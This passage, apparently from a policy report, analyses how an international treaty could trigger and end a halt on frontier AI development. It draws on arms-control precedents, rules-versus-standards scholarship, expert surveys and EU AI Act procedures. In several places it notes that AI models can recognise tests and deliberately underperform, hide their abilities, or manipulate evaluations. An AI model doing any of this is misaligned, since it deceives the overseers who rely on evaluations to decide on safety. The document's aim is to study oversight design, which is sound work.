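The poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 tested this arrangement. The attackers used a Novichok nerve agent, from a family that was not on the schedules. Using it was still illegal, because the poisoning served no permitted purpose. The parties later added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, but the change took effect only in June 2020. A convention with only lists would not have covered these agents for at least 27 months. Chlorine is still unlisted because water companies need it, but using it as a weapon is also forbidden.

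The general rule's weakness is that it requires proof of intent, which inspectors cannot measure the way they can weigh a chemical. It therefore works best after an attack or when a stock has no plausible civilian use.

### How the IAEA turned "cannot be excluded" into kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%.

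The IAEA's definition is almost the same as OpenAI's conclusion that it could not rule out a critical capability in Astra. But the IAEA answered the question once and published the result as a weight, so its inspectors do not have to reopen the argument for each country.

The figure does not make a smaller diversion legal. Critics also consider it too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The agency's figure allows for manufacturing losses, which skilled bomb-makers can reduce. The 20% boundary has a different flaw, because enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A stock just below the line is therefore much closer to a bomb than its enrichment level makes it seem. A base model just below a compute limit could be in a similar position if a little post-training were enough to make it dangerous.

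### Which lessons carry over to AI

The argument over the 150-kiloton limit was about a correction factor that the treaty did not contain. An AI treaty would need to settle comparable rules in advance, such as how hard testers must try to elicit a capability and how they convert scores from an old test to a new one. It should also specify who may change these rules. Otherwise, each government can choose the correction that supports the conclusion it wants.

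The 1988 experiments suggest taking joint measurements before ratification. American and Chinese inspectors could meter the same training run, give the same model the same tests, and compare results. If the results differed by a factor of two, both sides would know before either had accused the other of a violation.

The comparison is much weaker on the physical side. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium-235 can do the same thing today as in 1980, and a calibration at Semipalatinsk improved the estimates for past explosions as well as future ones. A FLOP is precisely defined, but the capability that a given number of FLOPs produces changes with every improvement in training methods. Benchmark scores are even less stable, as PauseAI's 86% cutoff on MMLU showed. Negotiators could therefore leave a weight or yield limit unchanged for decades, but an AI threshold would need regular recalibration.

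AI models can recognise a test and perform worse on it, whereas a bomb releases the same energy whether or not there is a measuring cable beside it. Access to the object being measured, which solved the seismic problem, would therefore solve only part of the AI one.

Test-ban treaties could also tolerate more error than a halt trigger can. American officials could study the pattern of more than 200 Soviet tests, and one explosion of 170 kilotons was not a disaster. Hafemeister quotes the negotiator Paul Nitze, whose standard for verification was to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". For nuclear tests, that could mean years. A halt trigger has to correctly classify a single training run, perhaps within weeks, and an allowance for "one or two slight, unintended breaches" would make little sense if one breach could produce the dangerous model.

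The 150-kiloton limit also came when both sides had little need for bigger tests, so it is poor evidence that governments will accept a numerical limit that stops work they value. The INF Treaty is a more encouraging precedent because it required sacrifices. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it, including 654 SS-20s, which carried three warheads each. But inspectors could count those missiles and watch their destruction, while a government that deletes a model's weights cannot easily prove that no copy remains.

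## When does a precise rule beat an open standard?

Legal scholars would call the 150-kiloton limit a rule and the Biological Weapons Convention's "no justification" test a standard. A rule settles what is allowed before anyone acts, whereas a standard leaves that to whoever judges the case. A speed limit of 100 km an hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Either way, a court has to find out how fast the car was going, but under the standard it also has to decide how fast was too fast.

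*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people have to predict what a judge will decide, and the judge then has to work out the content for that case. People are also more likely to behave as the law intends if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

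Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. A rule can be crude, like one FLOP limit for every model, or elaborate, with separate limits for chatbots, biology models and self-driving cars. Adding detail could therefore address the complaint that a FLOP limit ignores what a model is for, but not the complaint that nobody knows what 10^24 FLOP will achieve in 2028, because that problem comes from fixing the number in advance.

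### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and discretion

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would stop a harmless weather model that needed more compute than that, but allow a model specialised in dangerous virology that needed less.

A rule that misses some cases it should cover will miss more once people know where the gap is. A tax loophole that lawmakers expected few people to use becomes common when accountants tell their clients about it. AI developers could similarly use distillation or selective testing to stay below a limit.

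The usual remedy for a rule's failures is to give officials discretion. *Discretion and Rules* (Schneider 1992) argues that rules are bound to fail in some cases and be unfair in others, and that discretion reduces these problems but dilutes the advantages of rules and invites abuse. A halt rule would stop a company with excellent security at the same point as one that left its model weights unprotected. A regulator with discretion could treat the two differently, but it could also exempt a national champion, and foreign rivals would have trouble telling whether an exemption reflected good security or favoritism.

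Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, looks for compromises between rules and "rulelessness". One is to let officials and citizens soften rigid rules in ways the legal system accepts as legitimate. A mistaken exception affects few people in most areas of law, but a mistaken exception to a halt on AI development could allow the one training run that the rule existed to prevent. The power to make exceptions to a halt therefore needs much tighter control.

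### How often someone would apply the trigger

Kaplow argues that a rule is worth writing when people will use it often, because regulators pay to write it only once. Suppose a regulator needs ten uplift trials to choose a good limit, and each costs $1.9 million, as Active Site's did. The trials would cost $19 million in total. If an expert assessment under an open standard costs $1 million more than checking a number, the rule becomes cheaper after 19 assessments.

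The more often someone has to check a trigger's condition, the stronger the case for a precise rule, even if a halt might happen only once. A speed limit, for example, applies to every journey, not only to those that end in a fine. A compute limit could apply to hundreds of training runs, while a trigger based on whether AI can replace a company's researchers would apply to far fewer models, each needing its own investigation.

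*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives several reasons why rules for frontier AI are hard to write. The systems are new, complex and varied, they change quickly, and only a handful of companies build them. Expertise is concentrated in those companies, although governments have set up safety institutes to catch up. By Kaplow's reasoning, these conditions mean that rules take more effort to write and that the effort is spread over fewer cases.

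The conclusion is weaker for a halt than for ordinary regulation, because writing and applying the trigger costs very little compared with the harm a wrong decision could do. A needless halt could cost companies billions of dollars, and a missed danger could do far more damage. Spending $19 million on a limit the regulator uses once would be worthwhile if it made a serious mistake much less likely.

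Standards also lose some of their usual advantage when the decision has to come before the harm. A court that judges a driver after a crash knows things that lawmakers could not have known, such as the weather and the state of the road. Someone deciding whether to halt AI development has to predict the harm, often with evidence from the developer, but still knows more about current models than a drafter did years earlier.

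The choice also affects who bears the uncertainty. With a precise limit, a developer knows where it must stop, while the public bears the risk that the number is wrong. With an open standard, the developer cannot be sure what a judge will decide, and may stay well below the likely limit to avoid having to abandon an expensive model. That caution would be useful, but it depends on an outside judge, because a developer that applies the standard to itself has little reason to hold back.

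### Why some scholars would begin with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) consider the choice between precise rules and open standards for frontier AI regulation in general. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to develop AI safely, under close oversight from regulators and third parties. Meanwhile, they say, governments should urgently build up their own expertise, and the requirements should probably become more precise over time.

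The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues say that relying more on rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

Some of the assumptions matter less for a halt. A developer may well know the best way to protect its model weights, so a detailed rule could lock in a worse method, but stopping a training run doesn't require inventing a method. The assumption that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest matters more, because a company that has to improve its security can usually keep selling its product, while a halt threatens the product. The advice therefore works for halts only if the close oversight is in place from the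 start. Without it, a broad principle leaves the decision with the developer, as the companies' safety frameworks do.

### Companies large enough to influence a standard

Kaplow's analysis assumes that regulators know how much compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops this assumption and uses bank capital as its example. A regulator with a standard can watch what banks do before it sets the exact requirement, and so learn how much compliance costs them. But a very large bank knows that the regulator is watching, and can act in a way that leads to a more lenient requirement.

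Suppose, for example, that a precaution is worth 10 to the public and costs a company 6 if the company takes it from the beginning, but 13 if the company adds it later. A rule makes the company take the precaution at once, for a net gain of 4. Under a standard, the company can wait until the regulator decides. By then the precaution costs more than it is worth, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits doesn't require it, and the company has saved 6 by waiting.

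A frontier AI company can make a halt more expensive by building data centres and promising customers the next model before anyone asks whether the risk is "unacceptable". No single company could do this in a market with many small ones, but only a few companies develop frontier AI.

Kotowski and colleagues conclude that rules are immune to this kind of manoeuvre, but their model assumes perfect enforcement, so nobody can get around a rule by gaming its measure. It also assumes a regulator will enforce a rule it has announced even when it would rather not, because failing to do so has drawbacks of its own. A government that could amend a compute limit just before a major training run would be no more bound by it than Anthropic was by its promise to pause, and companies would have good reason to treat the limit as negotiable.

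Their regulator also knows how much the precaution is worth to the public. In AI this is the biggest unknown, so learning about companies' costs is less useful than it is in banking.

### The cost of missed dangers and false halts

A simple formula brings together the two ways in which a trigger can go wrong:

expected cost = p·m·M + (1 − p)·f·F

Here p is the probability that a model is dangerous, m is the share of dangerous models that the trigger misses, and f is the share of harmless models that it stops. M is the loss from a missed danger, and F is the loss from a false halt. The first term is the expected loss from missed dangers, and the second is the expected loss from false halts.

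The inputs below are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and that missing the danger causes a loss of 100 units while a false halt causes a loss of 10. The table compares a precise rule that works as intended, the same rule after developers have learned to game it, and a judge with a financial interest in continuing development.

| Trigger | Dangers missed (m) | False halts (f) | Cost of missed dangers | Cost of false halts | Total |
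|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, not gamed | 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Same rule, gamed | 40% | 20% | 8.0 | 1.6 | 9.6 |
| Interested judge | 30% | 5% | 6.0 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

The rule stops four times as many harmless models as the judge, but it is still much better if nobody games it. Some gaming does not erase this advantage, because the judge becomes better only once the rule misses more than 24% of dangerous models, which is over twice the intended rate. If drafters are unsure whether developers will game the rule, it has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of gaming is below about 47%.

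These results depend heavily on the inputs. If only 5% of models are dangerous, the interested judge does better than even an ungamed rule, with an expected loss of about 2.0 against 2.4. The two are equal when about 7% are dangerous. The judge also does better than the ungamed rule if the loss from a false halt is more than about 33 units instead of 10. People who think that AI is probably safe, or that a halt would cause very large losses, can therefore be consistent in preferring open wording.

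If a missed danger causes 1,000 units of harm, the break-even miss rate rises from 24% to 29.4%, close to the judge's miss rate of 30%. False halts then hardly affect the comparison, and the better trigger is the one that misses fewer dangers.

A judge without a financial interest could change the comparison more than any of these adjustments. If such a judge missed 15% of dangers and wrongly stopped 10% of harmless models, the expected loss would be 3.8, almost as low as under the ungamed rule and far lower than under the gamed one. Much of the case for a precise rule therefore depends on the assumption that developers would otherwise judge their own models.

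The model ignores that, in practice, its error rates would depend on each other and change over time. Lowering a cutoff usually catches more real dangers but also stops more harmless AI models. A fixed compute limit misses more dangers each year as training becomes more efficient, even if nobody tries to game it. A judge with a stake in the outcome probably makes the most mistakes when a halt would be most expensive, which may be when the AI model is most capable.

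The formula also covers only one decision and ignores how competitors respond. A false halt can end once someone discovers the mistake, but a dangerous model may not be recoverable. If the possible harm includes human extinction, people will disagree about whether any finite number can represent it.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers in 2025 about the same trade-off, focusing on AI systems that automate AI research. They invited 182 people and 25 agreed: seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from non-profits. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which could be a halt or something milder.

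Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but they disagreed about whether red lines would help, and even supporters saw practical difficulties. If a more concrete line is "more decoupled" from the risk, as the forecasting researcher said, a precise rule in the cost model has a higher miss rate even before anyone games it.

A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another worried about false halts, since AI might reach a threshold without much happening and a ban would then have prevented useful progress for nothing. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which fairly summarizes the case for a rule when the alternative is a judge with a stake in the decision.

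Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it directly. One wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed. Better information would help any judge make fewer errors, but someone would still have to decide when to stop. Transparency alone therefore works like an open standard without a named judge.

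The interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how common each view is. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations, and seven worked at companies whose AI development a halt could stop. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before the agent incidents of 2026 and before METR concluded that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so some participants may have since changed their minds.

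### Signing a treaty and responding to a breach

Governments can sign vague text more easily because each can read it as allowing what it already does. The vagueness becomes a problem later, when someone has to apply the text to a particular company that may have billions of dollars at stake.

A numerical threshold makes negotiators argue about where the limit should fall before they sign, and almost any number favours some countries over others. A country whose developers get more capability from each operation can accept a lower FLOP limit than a country that relies on huge data centres. Negotiators may therefore fail to agree on a number even when they all want some limit. With open wording, they could sign a treaty and set up an organisation to choose the number later, but the limit would then depend on their governments accepting its choice.

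A precise rule is more useful after the signing, when someone breaks the agreement. A government that wants to impose sanctions needs others to join, and each may hesitate if it expects the rest to stay out. Suppose sanctions work only if all five major governments take part, and each independently has a 70% chance of judging that a rival has crossed an open standard. The chance that all five agree is 17%. If they accept one shared measurement that has a 70% chance of showing a breach, they can act together 70% of the time.

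This result depends on requiring all five governments to agree. If three were enough, independent judgements would produce a majority for action 84% of the time. An open standard is therefore much easier to enforce by majority vote than when each government has a veto. In practice the judgements would not be independent, because allies tend to support one another and governments protect their own companies.

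A precise limit exposes cheating only if other countries can verify the regulated quantity, as the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit showed. When reliable records are available, a precise limit also protects a government that complies, because the government can use them to show that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP. The same records would not settle an accusation under a treaty that prohibits only "unacceptable risk".

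## Can a treaty combine open wording with technical tests?

A treaty can prohibit a danger in general terms and also include technical tests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its lists of chemicals. Drafters of an AI halt could have a technical body update the definitions, let any one of several indicators trigger a review, require developers to prove safety above a crude numerical threshold, or let inspectors act against evasion. These designs fix some weaknesses of pure rules and pure standards but create new ones.

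### What experts want each threshold to do

Specialists broadly support using several kinds of threshold together. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024, out of 379 invited. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts from government, business, academia and civil society. Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

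The survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards, whereas a capability threshold takes safeguards into account. The table gives average ratings.

| Type | Support for having it | Role that respondents supported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | 1.13 | Show when a model needs more safeguards (1.21) |
| Risk threshold | 1.07 | Inform decisions about release (1.22) |
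| Red line | 1.01 | Decide when to shut down a released system (1.07) or pause development (0.93) |
| Compute threshold | 0.28 | Pick out models for closer scrutiny (0.68) |

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). They agreed only moderately that it should be numerical (0.62), and almost a third had no view either way. They rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08).

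The results are less helpful on when to test. Respondents wanted checks before deployment (1.46) more than during training (0.83), and were roughly neutral about checks before training (0.46). A halt works best before training, but the only measure available then is compute, which had the least support. Private-sector respondents leaned against using compute to select models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79).

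Respondents agreed that a company should pause development if a model crosses a red line (1.27), or if it crosses a capability threshold and the company cannot add adequate safeguards (0.83). But they also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate (1.13), so a company could dispute whether the second rule required it to pause. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have made thresholds seem desirable by presupposing their use. The survey also predates the agent incidents of 2026.

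### A ban in the treaty, definitions in an annex

Under this design, the treaty would contain a rule such as "no AI system may substantially help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction". A technical body would decide which tests and scores count as substantial help, and could replace an outdated benchmark without governments having to renegotiate the treaty. That body would then make the most important decisions, so its membership, voting rules and speed would matter as much as the treaty text.

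The EU's AI Act is the closest working example, although it does not halt development. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission must amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect technical change, such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Almost two years after the Commission got this power in August 2024, the threshold was still 10^25, although training had become much more efficient.

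The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 97* explains part of the difficulty. The Commission first consults experts from each member state. After it adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make changes.

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. A threshold that was right when adopted could therefore be 2.4 times too high if it took effect six months later. A halt treaty could avoid this delay by applying tighter limits immediately and letting governments object afterwards, while requiring approval before loosening any limit.

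The Act also has a scientific panel that can warn the European Commission about particular models. The Commission took almost a year to recruit the panel's 60 members, from June 2025 to June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for AI providers and reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and other European Economic Area countries.

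A formal alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel. The Commission's AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it, but it can pause the deadline by asking for more information. A panel request for documents from a developer needs the support of a third of the members, and the AI Office can still refuse it.

The panel is independent of the companies, but it can only issue alerts, and the AI Office decides how to respond. In a world treaty, the equivalent office would answer to governments that want their own companies to succeed. Treaty drafters could let the panel order a short pause itself, or require the office to publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert.

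Staffing also limits how fast such a body can work. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that does the evaluations had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

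### The Code of Practice and the Athens certifiers

The EU fills in the Act's general duties through a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Each company that signs writes its own safety and security framework. The Code allows a signatory to continue developing a model only if the systemic risks are acceptable, but the signatory judges this itself, using its own criteria.

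Even the more detailed parts of the Code need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Code names four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist. It did not appear until October 2026, almost three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began. If clarifying these responsibilities takes that long, a technical body would need much longer to agree on what "acceptable" means for a virology score.

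*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues, more basically, that the Act's category of "systemic risk" works less as a threshold for intervention than as a stand-in for how little anyone knows about these models. That is a fair description of the phrase, but the Act's compute figure still gives regulators a definite place to start.

Participants at the December 2025 session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference series on AI and the rule of law, discussed another way to turn general red lines into tests. This session was the London workshop that proposed seven areas for red lines. According to The Future Society, many participants warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means of verification, and there was strong consensus that independent outsiders should evaluate models before deployment.

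They considered a regulated market for this work. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, and licensed private organisations would write the technical criteria and check AI models against them. The idea was based on UL Solutions, a company that certifies the safety of consumer and industrial products. A certifier could probably revise a test much faster than the EU can amend its Act. But if developers choose and pay their certifier, the most lenient one will attract the most customers. A treaty body could reduce this problem by assigning certifiers to developers and paying the certifiers from a common fund.

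Some participants wanted to start from the existing biological and chemical weapons conventions and have courts rule that their prohibitions cover AI. This would avoid negotiating a new ban, but courts usually rule after someone has brought a case, so a ruling would come late for halting development.

### Several alarms below the real line

A treaty could also set warning levels that start a review before a model becomes dangerous. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on when to brake instead of negotiating a permanent speed limit. Wagman's suggested indicators include:

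- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing;
- development practices that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

If the evidence showed danger growing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified steps. The Future Society would include real incidents and near-misses in that evidence, since they can show that models are approaching a red line or that a new one is needed.

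Drafters who use several indicators have to decide how many must flag a model. As an invented example, suppose there are five indicators with independent errors, each of which catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule for starting a review | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed if a developer disables three indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
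| Any one of five | 1% | 41% | 16% |
| At least two of five | 9% | 8% | 64% |

A rule that lets any one indicator start a review is much harder to game, but it flags many harmless models. These false alarms are tolerable if a review takes a few weeks, but not if every alarm stops development. Real indicators would also fail together more often than the table assumes. A model that hides its abilities could score low on every test at once, so some indicators, such as compute records and staff reports, should not depend on how the model behaves.

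The warning level also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the real line is a METR time horizon of 160 hours, about one working month, and a review and government decision together take six months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 3.2-fold in that time, so the warning would have to come at about 50 hours. Allowing for a 2.3-fold error in the human timings would lower the warning level to 22 hours. The best models already manage tasks that take people about a working week, so the 22-hour warning would have gone off.

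If several models pass the warning level and nothing bad happens, governments may start to treat reviews as a formality, or raise the level to avoid them. A treaty could help prevent this by setting a deadline for each review and a default if the reviewers miss it, such as stopping training until they finish.

### Making the developer prove safety

Some mixed designs use a numerical threshold to decide who bears the burden of proof, as the AI Act does on a small scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider whose model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the argument if the provider cannot show this, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.3*.

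The two weeks can start before training ends, as soon as the provider knows the model will meet the condition. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's introductory text, providers should know in advance because training takes considerable planning. The Commission's guidelines allow a provider to contest the presumption with evidence about a model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

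In a halt treaty, this arrangement would stop training when the evidence was inconclusive, until the developer had made its case. The exact compute threshold would also matter less. A harmless weather model that needed 10^25 FLOP could pass after a short review, so drafters could set the threshold low without banning everything above it.

Deciding what counts as proof would be hard. If current evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, as the UK's institute has said, a strict judge would never approve a system above the threshold, and the presumption would become a ban. A lenient judge would accept whatever the developer submitted. The developer would also choose which evidence to submit, so the treaty would need the same protections against selective testing that any other capability threshold needs.

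The EU's experience is weak evidence of how well this would hold up. A provider that loses a dispute under the AI Act can continue training, so it has much less reason to fight than a company facing a halt.

### Looking past the letter

A treaty can also let inspectors treat an activity as prohibited when it falls outside a rule's wording but has the effect the rule forbids. The AI Act contains two versions of this idea. Technology's Legal Edge explains that, under the guidelines, a smaller or more efficient variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it did, which closes one known loophole. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its training compute, based on criteria such as the size of its dataset and the number of its users. That power can cover methods nobody had thought of when the Act was written.

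A similar clause would help with red lines that depend on human approval. Participants at the Athens session expected governments and companies to claim that superficial human oversight was enough, and noted that it is hard to tell whether a person is "rubber-stamping" a machine's decision. An inspector with a broad power could check the records. If a manager had approved 500 changes that an AI system proposed to its own successor, rejected none and spent 20 seconds on each, the inspector could treat the system as improving itself without human approval.

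An open-ended clause, such as one covering any activity with "substantially the same effect" as a banned one, brings back the uncertainty that precise rules remove. A developer could stay within every numerical limit in the treaty and still not know whether its next training run was legal, and a rival government could use the clause to harass the developer.

Some limits on the power would reduce this risk. Inspectors could be allowed to use it only to extend a prohibition, not to grant an exemption. Each order could lapse after 60 days unless a panel from several countries confirmed it. If the panel published its decisions, developers would learn where the boundary was, and the technical body could turn the most common cases into ordinary rules.

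### What would let development resume

The condition for ending a halt is often vaguer than the one for starting it. MIRI's 2025 draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but its suggested conditions for ending the agreement include "strong misuse and proliferation controls" and a global AI project that "proceeds with due caution". These phrases are too vague to show when the ban is over.

Existing treaties offer little precedent. Finke looked at a range of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with a specific criterion that would void the whole treaty once its goal was reached. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

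Finke considers how well a condition tracks the danger, how easily people can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used it. If governments fear AI as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, tracking the danger matters most. Progress in safety research and public preparedness tracks the danger well, but it is harder to verify than a fixed date.

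A testable safety condition could mislead. In a study that Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the public could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that allowed training to resume once no tester beat all ten cases in 3,000 hours would have approved a system that failed within a week of public testing. A better condition would include an open challenge, with enough time and a large enough prize to attract skilled attackers.

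An incident count is easier to verify, and one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025. But people who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents on purpose, and a year with few incidents under a halt doesn't show that unrestricted development would be safe.

Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, and the parties would have to accept the conditions that the new organisation proposed. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, to give the other parties time to respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up.

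The weak point is the default if the parties agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The limit would apparently end after five years, so a country that wanted to race would only have to block an agreement. If the limit continued instead, a country that wanted a permanent halt could get one the same way. Continuing the limit is safer where a mistake could be irreversible, but fewer governments would sign a treaty that they might never be able to end.

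The technical body would also have to keep lowering the compute limit throughout the halt and work out how to end it. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, after five years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10^27 FLOP. Even threefold yearly gains would compound to 243-fold.

### A model below the compute line that beats the virologists

Suppose a developer is training a model that will take 6 × 10^24 FLOP and already scores 58% on a virology test. As in the earlier example, 40 virologists working without AI averaged 40% on the same test, with a 95% interval of 35% to 45%.

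The AI Act would not presume that this model poses a systemic risk, because its compute is below 10^25. The scientific panel could issue an alert if it learned of the score and 31 members voted to do so, and the AI Office would have two weeks to respond. The Commission could then designate the model as posing a systemic risk. The developer would have to manage the model's risks but could continue training, and could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", as Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act shows.

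Now suppose a halt treaty combines all four designs. It bans AI systems that give ordinary people expert-level help with biological weapons, and also has:

- a presumption of danger above 10^25 FLOP;
- a warning level of 30% on the virology test;
- a rule that an expert-level score moves the burden of proof to the developer.

The test would catch the model even though the compute presumption would miss it. A review would have started when the half-trained model scored above 30%. A score of 58% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the model's true level is probably at least 48%, which is above the whole interval for virologists. The model would therefore count as expert-level whoever had the burden of proof. The developer would then have to pause training and show that the model could not give novices dangerous help.

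The developer could reply that a test score is not the same as practical help, and point to Active Site's trial, in which people with AI did no better on the core exercises than people without it. This defence is reasonable, so the treaty should let the developer support it with an uplift trial of its own model. But a small trial would probably find no clear difference even if the model was dangerous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 15%, a trial would need about 280 people, almost twice as many as Active Site recruited. The technical body would have to specify the required size in advance, and the pause would last for months.

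If the trial found little uplift, training could resume with regular tests. If it found a lot, the developer might remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, and testers would try to restore it with extra training before letting the work continue.

The body would also have learned that 6 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to reach expert level in virology, and would presumably want to lower its compute presumption. If that took six months, as it could under the EU's procedure, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the compute needed to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A new threshold of 5 × 10^24 could then miss the next developer, so the body should set it well below the compute used by the model it has just caught.

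The harder case is a developer that trains the model to score 20%. The model would cross neither the compute line nor the warning level, so no review would start. Inspectors could use the clause against evasion, but only if something made them suspicious, such as a whistleblower or an unusual amount of virology in the training data. To check their suspicion, they would need access to the data and the unfinished model.
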